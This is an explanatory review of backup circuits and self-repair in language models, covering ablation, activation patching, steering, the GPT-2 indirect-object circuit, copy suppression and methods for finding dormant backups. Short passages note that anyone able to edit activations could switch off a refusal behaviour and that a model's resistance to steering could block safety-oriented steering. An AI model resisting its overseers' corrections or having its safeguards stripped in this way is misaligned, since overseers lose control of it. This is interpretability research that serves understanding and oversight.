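# Backup circuits in language models and the reliability of activation interventions

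## What is a backup circuit, and what does an activation intervention do?

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For many behaviours, the network has more than one way to produce the same output. A backup circuit is a set of components that contributes little to a behaviour while the model runs normally but takes over when someone removes the primary circuit, the components that usually produce the behaviour. An activation intervention is a deliberate change to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Researchers use these interventions to find which parts of a model cause a behaviour and to suppress or strengthen behaviours. Backup circuits complicate both uses because removing components that normally produce a behaviour can leave the output almost unchanged.

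The standard example of a backup circuit comes from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three components normally supply the name, and that when those are removed, eight others largely make up for the loss.

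### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 and the other models discussed here are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the picture of them that much later work uses. At each token position the model keeps a vector, that is, a list of numbers: hundreds of them in a small model, tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts out as a code for the token itself. Each layer takes its input from the vector and adds its own result:

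h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

Here h_l is the vector after layer l, a_l is the contribution of the layer's attention heads, and m_l is that of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). The running sum is the residual stream. An activation is the stream's value at one layer and one position, or the vector that a single component produces. Components only add to the stream, so what an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless some component adds the negative of it. Information can therefore bypass any single component.

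Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a weight for each position up to the current one, takes the weighted sum of the vectors there, passes it through learned matrices and adds the result at the current position. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs are added together. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the activation by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (these are the neurons) and multiplies by a second matrix (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

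Modern transformers also normalize the stream before each of these blocks and before the output. A common variant, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then applies a learned scaling. Without the learned scaling, (3, 4) becomes roughly (0.85, 1.13). If the 4 came from one component and we remove it, the vector becomes (3, 0), which normalizes to roughly (1.41, 0). The first normalized entry is now two thirds larger, even though the 3 itself didn't change. This rescaling accounts for part of what looks like compensation in real models.

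At the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the normalized residual stream vector into one raw score per token, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The logit margin is the right token's logit minus a named competitor's. With "Mary" as the right token and "John" as the competitor, a margin of 2 makes "Mary" about 7.4 times as probable. If the final normalization factor is held fixed, the step from residual stream to logits is linear, so each logit is a sum of contributions, one per component. A component's contribution is called its direct effect.

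### Ablation, patching and steering

Take a toy model in which the final stream has only two numbers, the logit of "Mary" and the logit of "John", and ignore normalization. The token code contributes (1, 1), attention head A contributes (3, 0) and an MLP layer contributes (0, 1). The sum is (4, 2) and the margin is 2. Ablation means removing a component's contribution and observing what changes, but something has to stand in its place, and the choice matters:

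| What replaces head A's output | Value | Final stream | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact model) | (3, 0) | (4, 2) | 2 |
| Zeros (zero ablation) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | −1 |
| The head's average over many texts (mean ablation) | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | 0 |
| Its output on an unrelated text (resample ablation) | (0, 1) | (1, 3) | −2 |
| Its output on the same sentence with the names' roles swapped (patching) | (0, 3) | (1, 5) | −4 |

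In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, since zero has no special meaning for most activations, but they prefer activation patching to both. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. With a well-chosen pair of prompts, it isolates a single difference, such as which name is the answer.

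Patching can go in two directions. Noising puts an activation from the altered ("corrupted") prompt into the run on the original ("clean") one, and tests whether the component is necessary to keep the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run, and tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Careful studies also use controls. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a patch counts as evidence for a circuit only if it restores more of the behaviour than patching the same heads from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, and more than patching an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit.

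The table assumes that nothing downstream reacts. Suppose instead that after zero ablation of head A, the MLP layer contributes (2, 1) rather than (0, 1). The stream then ends at (3, 2), and the logit of "Mary" has fallen by 1, whereas losing the direct effect alone would have lowered it by 3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect, which here is −1 − (−3) = 2. The term covers such compensation whatever its cause, and real models show a good deal of it.

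An intervention can also target a direction, a line in activation space along which the model represents a concept. Let r be a vector of length 1 on that line. The product r·h (multiply matching entries and add) measures how much of the concept the activation h contains, and

h′ = h − r(r·h)

removes that amount. With h = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), r·h is 2, the formula subtracts (1.2, 1.6), and what remains is (0.8, −0.6), whose product with r is zero.

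Steering adds a vector v with a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αv

With the same direction for v and α = 5, steering changes the activation (2, 1) to (5, 5) and raises its content along the direction from 2 to 7. With α = −2, the result is (0.8, −0.6), the same as removal, but only because this activation's content is 2. Removal subtracts however much content each activation has, while steering adds the same vector to every activation. On another text, where the content was 0.5, removal leaves 0, but steering with α = −2 leaves −1.5 and so pushes the model past neutral into the opposite of the concept.

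### Three forms of redundancy

Redundancy means that several sites (components, directions or layers) can each support the same behaviour. In its simplest form, several copies are active all the time. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so if we test each rock by asking what would have happened without it, we conclude that neither broke the bottle.

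In a model this is an OR gate. Let routes A and B each carry a signal of 1, and let the behaviour appear at full strength, also 1, if at least one of them is active. The table gives the loss of behaviour after each ablation, next to two other ways of wiring the same routes:

| Wiring | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either route is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive: each route supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
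| AND: the behaviour needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating either route of the OR gate alone has no effect, but ablating both removes the behaviour, so ranking components by single ablations would lead to discarding both. Denoising, by restoring A in a run where both routes are silent, brings back the whole behaviour, an effect of 1. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the two measurements, here 0 − 1 = −1, an interaction effect, which measures how much one component's importance depends on the state of the others. The paper attributes the low noising scores of GPT-2's backup heads to negative interactions like this one. It also shows that the effects of ablating components individually need not predict the effect of ablating them together. In GPT-2 small, ablating all 144 attention heads lowered the IOI margin less than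 ablating only the 26 heads of the known circuit.

It is less certain how often real models contain a clean OR gate. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous, fully redundant causes in a large language model, and that parallel contributions are more often additive, so removing any one of them visibly changes the output. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted the connections inside GPT-2 small by comparing noising with denoising. They found near-OR gates, in which cutting one connection barely changed the output. On the IOI task, these gates almost always joined components with the same function.

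A dormant backup gives the same ablation results as an always-active copy, but it carries no signal in the intact model. Suppose B is silent whenever A is active, so that B's signal is 1 minus A's. Ablating B removes nothing, and ablating A switches B on, so the behaviour survives in both cases. B is like Billy's rock if it arrives just after Suzy's and matters only if she misses. Denoising can also miss a perfectly dormant backup, because the backup's output on the clean prompt contains nothing to restore. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of the intact model, taken one component at a time, can fail to distinguish such a backup from a component that does nothing. In practice, backups seldom make up for the whole loss, so ablating the primary circuit usually has some measurable effect.

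Recovery can also happen over many tokens of generated text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it, at every token, toward a direction associated with human body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound explanation of probability while the steering was still on. It made explicit, successful restarts like this in 3.8% of its steered responses, while four smaller models did so in under 1% of theirs.

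This can occur without a second circuit becoming active. It happens partly because a model takes its own earlier output as input. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening, that text alone prompted it to correct course in 7 to 13.5% of cases. However, on-topic text already written accounted for only about half of the improvement that followed a restart, so something else also helped the steered model stay on topic. An experiment that measures only the logits for one next token would not detect any of this.

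### Reliability, and two senses of "brittle"

A reliable intervention should be complete, meaning it removes the targeted behaviour, and selective, meaning it changes little else. Its effect should vary predictably with its strength. It should also be durable, so that it keeps working on new inputs and after further training of the model.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, defined numerical versions of the first two, called completeness and selectivity. They trained separate classifiers, or probes, to detect a property such as singular or plural from a model's activations. Completeness is how close the probe's prediction after the intervention comes to the intended one, and selectivity is how little the predictions for other properties change. Both range from 0 to 1. The overall score is their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S), which is pulled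 toward the lower of the two. For example, C = 0.9 and S = 0.5 give 0.64, and an intervention that does nothing scores 0 despite perfect selectivity. In BERT, an older model that fills in blanked words, every method they tested showed a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity, and methods that erase a property did far worse than methods that replace its value with another. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same measures on the much larger Llama-3-8B.

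A probe checks only one activation, though, so it can miss the same property elsewhere in the model. An intervention may remove a property from the activation at one layer and position, and so have a completeness of 1, yet leave the behaviour intact because another route carries the property. For the purpose of controlling a model, an intervention is complete only if the behaviour disappears.

Redundancy also makes an intervention's effects harder to predict. Suppose two routes each carry a full signal, but the behaviour needs only one signal's worth in total. Weakening both routes by up to 50% changes nothing, but beyond that the behaviour starts to decline. The effect of steering also changes unevenly with strength. McKenzie and colleagues found that weak steering did little and strong steering produced incoherent text. Because directions differed in sensitivity, they had to calibrate the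 strength for each one separately.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results hold only for the kind of prompts the experimenter used. With further training, a model may also learn to use a property again after someone has removed it. Canby and colleagues reasonably set that possibility aside because they wanted to know what an existing model uses. It can't be set aside when the removal is meant as a safeguard, because a property that returns after a little training was not safely removed.

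Researchers use "brittle" to describe both interventions and behaviours. An intervention is brittle when it fails to work, for instance because a backup restores what it removed. A wanted behaviour is brittle when one small change can destroy it. Both can depend on how many sites in the model support the behaviour. Suppose we permanently delete route B from the OR gate. Ablating A, which previously had no effect on the behaviour, now removes it. If the behaviour is deceiving users, an overseer can now reliably turn it off by ablating A. If it is refusing to help build a weapon, anyone who can edit the model's activations can turn it off the same way. Route A is then a single point of failure, a site whose loss alone removes a behaviour that people rely on.

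McKenzie and colleagues point out that resistance to steering could protect a model against hostile manipulation of its activations, but could equally block steering meant to make it safer, because the model cannot distinguish between the two.

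## Do language models compensate when a component is removed?

Language models usually compensate for a removed component, but only in part, and often without any backup circuit. Researchers first saw this in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, which remains the most closely measured example. They later found it in larger models and on ordinary text, and traced it to several mechanisms. In some, another component supplies the missing answer, while others only make the ablation look less harmful than the removed component's direct effect would suggest.

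### The name movers and their backups

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" over "John". The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates, it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56.

"Interpretability in the Wild" identified 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small mainly uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write into the residual stream that the name has already occurred, and where. Induction heads, which normally continue repeated sequences, add much the same information through a different mechanism. At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) use this information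 to write a vector that draws later heads' attention away from "John". Three name-mover heads then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Two negative name-mover heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. When every head outside this circuit is replaced by its average output, the model keeps 87% of the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John".

Most types of head came in several copies, so Wang and colleagues removed all three known name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes information about which name to produce but keeps the information that a name should come next. The margin fell by only 5%. When they measured direct effects again in the damaged model, heads that had contributed little now contributed most.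 They kept the eight strongest that had no other role in the circuit and called them backup name movers.

Of the eight backup heads, four behave like weaker name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John" and writes negatively. Two of the eight can't be reacting to the removal, because they are in layer 9, while two of the name movers are in layer 9 and the third is in layer 10. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and later layers can't affect earlier ones, so removing the name movers doesn't change the input to these two heads. They contribute a little whether or not the name movers are present. The other six are in layers 10 and 11 and can respond.

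In 2026 Gong and colleagues repeated the removal with zero ablation and a single sentence template, which gave an intact margin of 2.57:

| Heads removed | Fall in margin | Falls from removing each head alone, added up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name movers | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 8 backups | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All 11 | 1.30 | 0.67 |

Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times the damage that the single-head ablations predict, and 2.2 times the sum of the two groups' separate effects. Removing either group alone has little effect. With both groups removed, the model kept about half of its margin and still solved 71% of the prompts, so the correct name must also come from other sources. Wang and colleagues had already seen a sign of this when a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the isolated circuit and the full model very differently, with margins up to 3.09 apart.

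### Adding up the repair

Rearranging Rushing and Nanda's definition of self-repair gives a balance:

change in logit = change in the head's direct effect + self-repair

Because the logit is a sum of direct effects, self-repair here consists of the changes in later components' direct effects, plus any effect of a changed normalization factor. After resample ablation, the head's new output usually has a direct effect near zero on the right token, so the change in its direct effect is about minus the original value:

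change in logit ≈ −(direct effect) + self-repair

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. If the logit rises by 0.1 instead, self-repair is 0.6, more than the head contributed. If the logit falls by 0.7, the result is −0.2, which Rushing and Nanda regard as damage to later components rather than repair.

The identity also holds for a margin, since a margin is one logit minus another. Gong and colleagues measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the IOI margin before and after they removed the primary name movers. The row for everything else follows by subtraction:

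| Source | Intact | Primaries removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name movers | 2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| 8 backups | 0.567 | 1.680 | +1.113 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | 0.392 | +1.165 |
| Everything else | 0.261 | 0.218 | −0.043 |
| Margin | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 |

The removal eliminated a direct effect of 2.519, but the margin fell by only 0.284, so self-repair made up 2.235, or 89% of the loss. The backup heads' contribution tripled, which accounts for half of the repair. The other half came from the remaining heads, whose net contribution had counted against "Mary" before the removal but no longer did.

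The backups' response does matter, because when Gong and colleagues removed the primaries and also froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, the margin fell by a further 0.57. This is less than the 1.113 that the backups had added, presumably because other heads compensated in turn. The response is also gradual. When they turned the primaries down by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the size of the backups' output grew by 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%.

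### Other tasks and ordinary text

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) also found compensation in a model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, so the effect isn't limited to one sentence pattern in one small model. The Chinchilla model has 7 billion parameters, about 56 times as many as GPT-2 small. They tested factual recall with 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner plays professionally (baseball).

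Each layer's importance for the model's top token was measured in two ways. The first was the layer's direct effect on the token's logit. The second was the change in that logit under resample ablation, which replaces the layer's output with its output from another prompt, repeated for 15 other prompts. Ablating a layer removes its direct effect and may also disrupt later layers, so we would expect the logit to fall by at least the size of the direct effect. For most prompts and layers, it fell by less.

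McGrath and colleagues removed one layer at a time and recomputed the direct effect of every later layer. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Some MLP layers that had been lowering the top token's logit also lowered it less. At middle layers, where both effects are strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit between them. The higher figure often cited from the study, 92%, measures how predictable the compensation was. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the removed attention layer explained 92% of the variation in compensation across prompts.

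Self-repair can arise without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards robustness to missing parts. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout was the cause, but the study found self-repair in the Chinchilla model, which was trained without it. Dropout might still strengthen self-repair.

Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed single heads, using up to a million tokens per model from The Pile, the large, mixed text collection used to train Pythia. Because each head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, they averaged over the 2% of tokens where that effect was highest. Many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-7B showed self-repair, though it was incomplete on average.

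Self-repair varies too widely around these averages for a simple rule, such as "late heads recover 70%", to fit the data. For the same head, self-repair might be negligible on one token and exceed the direct effect on another, in which case ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects, but they had no clear relation to the effect of removing it. McGrath and colleagues had seen similar variation. Rushing and Nanda first suspected that ablating whole layers caused it, but it persisted when they removed one head at a time.

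Partial repair is a smaller problem for mapping circuits than for removing a behaviour. A few heads matter far more than the rest, as Rushing and Nanda point out, so an important head usually stands out even if an ablation shows only half of its effect. Heads near the cutoff can still be misclassified. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour needs more than a ranking of heads, because the behaviour itself can survive the ablation.

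### Backup heads and copy suppression

Quite different arrangements can produce the same amount of self-repair. In each row below, the ablated head has a direct effect of 3 on the right token's logit, the logit falls by only 1, and self-repair is therefore 2:

| Mechanism | Ablated head | Other components | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backup takes over | 3 → 0 | 0 → 2 | 3 → 2 |
| An opposing component falls silent | 3 → 0 | −2 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
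| Normalization scales up the rest by 1.1 | 3 → 0 | 20 → 22 | 23 → 22 |

Only the backup provides a new source for the answer. An opposing component was already cancelling most of the head's contribution in the intact model, so the head's net contribution was never more than 1, and none of it remains once the head is removed. Normalization enlarges what the other components were already contributing. A high self-repair score is therefore weak evidence of redundancy until we know which mechanism produced it.

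The backup name movers come closest to the first row. They tend to copy the names they attend to, but attend to those names less while the primary name movers are active. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) traced this to the weights connecting the two groups. When a name mover copies a name, its output reduces the backups' attention to that name. Without the name movers, this reduction disappears, and the backups attend more to "Mary" and copy it. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, one backup, head 6 of layer 10, increased its contribution to the margin from 0.07 to 0.21.

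It is less clear what the backups respond to. The name movers write along the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary". When McDougall and colleagues removed this direction from the signal that reaches the backups, most of the backups contributed about as much as before, so some other part of the name movers' output must control them.

Rushing and Nanda suggest a broader explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Each layer corrects a running prediction of the next token, and several heads in different layers can make the same correction. The earliest of these heads makes it and also leaves a signal that it has been made. If that head is removed, the signal is absent and a later head makes the correction. Some observations fit this hypothesis. The backup name movers move names in the intact model on other texts, and they start doing so on IOI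 sentences if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. In GPT-2 medium, adding three times a certain head's output to its own input reduced its direct effect, as would be expected if that output signalled that the correction had already been made.

The hypothesis can't apply to every head, though. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token aren't repaired. Gong and colleagues' results for the IOI circuit partly support this. Removing the induction heads lowered the margin by 1.34 and removing the S-inhibition heads by 1.31, while removing the name movers lowered it by only 0.28. In this circuit, compensation is strong at the last step and much weaker before it.

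Copy suppression belongs in the table's second row. McDougall and colleagues found that head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers, performs copy suppression on ordinary text. For example, given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because it has just occurred. The head matches this prediction to the earlier "love" and attends to it. It then writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

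The head's weights show this pattern for most of the vocabulary. For 96% of tokens, predicting the token made the head attend most strongly to that same token. For 85%, the token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most when attending to it. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this mechanism, it kept 77% of its effect on the model's output over a large sample of web text.

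On IOI sentences the name movers predict "Mary", so the negative name movers attend to "Mary" and suppress it. Removing the name movers takes away the prediction that triggers this suppression, so the negative heads subtract less from the margin and it partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues compared the contributions of all later heads before and after the removal and attributed 39% of the repair to the two negative heads. This is consistent with the earlier result that much of the recovery came from heads outside the backup group, but the figure covers only one task in one model. The team found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, but did not work out the mechanism there.

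### Normalization and erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda found repair even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later head or MLP layer can compensate. In Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer receive the same input, so only the final normalization comes between a last-layer head and the logits.

Let S be the number by which the final normalization divides the residual stream in the intact model, and S′ the number after the ablation. Let D be the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original S. Without renormalization, the new logit would be the old logit plus D. Dividing by S′ where the model used to divide by S multiplies this sum by S/S′:

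new logit = (S/S′) × (old logit + D)

Subtracting the old logit from both sides gives

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × D

Suppose the old logit is 10, the head's direct effect was 1 (so D = −1), and S/S′ is 1.05. The two terms are then 0.5 and −1.05, so the logit falls by 0.55 instead of 1. Self-repair is 0.45, although no other component has changed its output.

This requires S to be larger than S′, which it usually is. S is proportional to the length of the residual stream vector. A head that strongly supports the right token tends to write in the same direction as other components, so removing its output shortens the vector. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, S exceeded S′ on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero ablation can shorten the vector so much that the right token's logit rises even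 though the ablated head was increasing it.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization repairs about 30% of a removed head's direct effect, but they advise against treating the number as precise. For each token, they divided the repair due to normalization by the head's direct effect. The raw ratios were often extreme, so they counted those below 0% as 0% and those above 100% as 100%. An average of 30% could therefore mean that normalization repaired more than the whole direct effect on about 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest. In places, the paper also describes the figure as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity.

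The final rescaling in the formula multiplies every token's logit by the same factor, S/S′, so it can't by itself change which token ranks first. It makes an ablation look milder but doesn't restore an answer that the ablation has changed. Rescaling also doesn't explain most of the backup heads' response. When Gong and colleagues held all normalization factors in GPT-2 small at their values from the intact model, the backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in importance that they showed after the primary heads were removed.

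MLP layers contribute to self-repair mainly through erasure, which works like copy suppression. Rushing and Nanda give the example of an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by adding −0.7x. Ablating the early component also removes the response, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x, and self-repair is 0.7x. In the Hydra study by McGrath and colleagues, erasing MLP layers produced almost all of the compensation at layer 23, where compensation was most predictable. The study's clearest statistical result therefore has little to do with attention layers compensating for each other.

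Rushing and Nanda traced this repair to individual neurons. They removed a late head in each of four models and ranked the neurons of the final MLP layer by how much each compensated. A few neurons accounted for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top neuron alone restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In the smaller models, the top neurons had mostly been lowering the correct token's logit before the ablation, as erasure predicts. In Llama-7B, this was true on average only of the top-ranked neuron.

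The neurons that compensate for a removed head vary from token to token, so an experimenter cannot remove a fixed set of them along with the head. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the compensation on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Roughly 40% of the neurons in a layer also changed their contributions slightly, and those changes largely cancelled out.

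### How far the findings reach

Nearly all of these measurements concern direct effects on the next token's logit. A head may instead matter because later heads use its output, as they do with the S-inhibition heads, and the accounting identity is little help in determining whether the model replaces that kind of contribution. Rushing and Nanda also warn that ablation can produce activations that no real text would. Apparent repair may then be a side effect of those activations, as in the case of normalization. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization factors fixed.

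Compensation can also depend on the input, so an ablation that seems harmless on one set of inputs can still disable the model on another. An informal test from 2026 on Qwen1.5-1.8B, a small chat model, used a prompt that lists four fruits (Peach, Orange, Grape and Mango), then repeats three of them and leaves the model to supply the fourth. The clean prompt repeated Peach, Orange and Grape, making Mango the answer, and removing all 16 attention heads of layer 12 left 93% of the margin intact. The corrupted prompt repeated Peach, Mango and Grape, making Orange the answer, and the same ablation eliminated a margin of 10.7. This is a single pair of prompts, and the difference may arise because copying the list in its original order gives the right answer only on the clean prompt, which provides a second route to it.

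Most detailed accounts of the mechanisms come from GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models. The evidence for larger models is coarser. Llama-3.3-70B's recovery from steering unfolded over many tokens, so it does not show that other components take over within a single prediction. In 2026 Gong and colleagues tested eight models of up to 8 billion parameters on repeated sequences of random tokens. In each model they removed the four strongest induction heads and ten other heads that their method had identified as likely backups. This did between 1.9 and 22 times as much damage as removing the same four induction heads and ten random ones.

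The result shows that other heads also support the behaviour, but it does not show that they were dormant. In three of the eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B, removing the additional set did even more damage when it consisted of the ten heads that had mattered most when removed one at a time from the intact model. At least some of the redundancy in these larger models was therefore detectable before the primary heads were removed.

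## How can one tell whether a backup is absent or only dormant?

To tell an absent backup from a dormant one, a researcher has to remove the primary circuit and then measure the other components again. Ablating components one at a time from the intact model can't show that training removed a backup. If the backup was dormant before training, ablating it wouldn't have reduced performance then either, so finding no reduction after training doesn't show that the backup is gone.

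Ablating only the primary component doesn't show whether a backup is absent or dormant either. Suppose the primary component contributes 3 to a logit margin and a backup restores 2 of that when the component is ablated, so the margin falls by 1. After training, the primary component contributes 5 and the backup still restores 2. The ablation now lowers the margin by 3, three times as much as before, although the backup works just as well.

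### A backup that looks irrelevant

Gong and colleagues proved the general point with a very small model. Let q be 1 while the primary circuit is present and 0 once someone removes it. Two other components, b and n, both have an activation of 1, which ablation sets to 0. The strength of the answer is

q + (1 − q) × b

and n doesn't appear in the formula at all.

| Removed | Strength of the answer |
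|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| b | 1 |
| n | 1 |
| Primary circuit | 1 |
| Primary circuit and n | 1 |
| Primary circuit and b | 0 |

In the intact model, b and n have the same activation, and ablating either has no effect. Their gradients (the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes) are also the same. The gradient for b is 1 − q, which is 0 while the primary circuit is present, and the gradient for n is always 0. Any score computed from these three quantities therefore gives b and n the same rating, and they differ only in the last two rows.

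The proof shows that such a case is possible, but not that it occurs in real models. It also covers only scores that treat each component separately, and real backups can leave other traces.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turned the comparison in the table into a method, conditional co-ablation. The researcher must choose the primary set in advance but doesn't need to label the right answers. For the IOI task, the primary set was the three name movers, and the candidates were the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small. The method has five steps:

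1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record its logits and probabilities.
2. Ablate one candidate, record how the logits change, restore it and move on to the next.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the logits, which become the new baseline.
4. With the primary set still removed, ablate each candidate in turn and record how the logits change from the new baseline.
5. For each candidate, subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4. Rank the candidates by the result.

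The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across all tokens, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. With only two tokens, at probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the size is 0.16 × d², where d is the change in the gap between their logits. Suppose ablating a candidate changes the gap by 0.1 when the primary set is present and by 1 when the primary set has been removed. The size grows from 0.0016 to 0.16, so the candidate scores about 0.158. A head that changes the gap by 2 in both states has a size of 0.64 each time and scores 0. Step 4 alone would have ranked that head first, even though it is not a backup.

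The scan takes little compute. For GPT-2 small, it requires 283 runs over the prompts, plus one with the model intact. With 48 prompts, it took about six seconds on one GPU. Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes.

To test the method, Gong and colleagues checked how highly it ranked the eight known backup name movers. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

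| Ranking by | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best intact-state method (based on gradients) | 0.665 |
| Ablation after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Subtracting the intact-state score from the removed-state score also raised the gradient method to 0.938. Comparing the two states therefore matters much more than how each effect is measured. The choice of replacement value mattered little, since zero ablation gave the 0.941 and mean ablation gave 0.974.

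Removing any three heads disrupts a model, and the backups might be responding to that disruption. As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much their removal hurt task performance, and in how much it changed the output overall. When they used these sets as the primary set in place of the name movers, the known backups ranked no better than chance, at 0.40 ± 0.13. The backups' response therefore depends on which heads are removed rather than on how much the removal disrupts the model.

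These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. Only four of the eight known backups were among its top eight heads, and six were in its top 20. The benchmark is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues originally chose the eight for their large direct effects after the name movers were removed. A more independent test gave a weaker result. Gong and colleagues removed a primary set, froze one candidate at its intact output and measured how much further the behaviour fell, which is the amount of repair the candidate had provided. Across 12 cases covering name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads, the method's ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

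Results on other models were also mixed. A circuit is more complete when its response to an ablation is closer to the full model's. In all eight models tested on repeated random tokens, adding the heads the method chose made the circuit more complete than adding the same number of random heads. The chosen heads did better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight.

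The known backups were also less hidden than component b. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output correlated with that of the name movers, and reached an AUC of 0.93 without removing anything. The proof doesn't cover this measure because it compares pairs of components. The measure finds heads that are active together, but they may not be able to replace each other.

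Conditional co-ablation can also miss backups. If two backups can each replace the primary circuit, they form an OR gate once it is removed, so both score zero. If the behaviour survives after the primary set is removed, near-zero scores therefore don't show that backups are absent.

### Was the component dormant at all?

A component can become more important after an ablation without having been dormant before it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many apparent backups were already working against the primary component in the intact model, as happens in copy suppression. A series of graded ablations can distinguish the end of this opposition from a backup switching on, but a single ablation can't.

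Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. Each statement had a twin that differed only in the fact asserted and had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the difference between the two answers. They set the core to a series of values, or doses. At dose 1 the core keeps its normal value, at −1 it takes its value from the twin, and at 0 its value is halfway between the two and carries no information about the answer.

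At each dose they measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer. A component that switches on would stay flat down to some dose and then rise. One that responds in proportion follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

Suppose own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5. The component contributes −1 in the intact model, 0.5 at dose 0 and 2 at dose −1. A researcher who made only the full swap would see the contribution change from −1 to 2 and might report a newly recruited backup.

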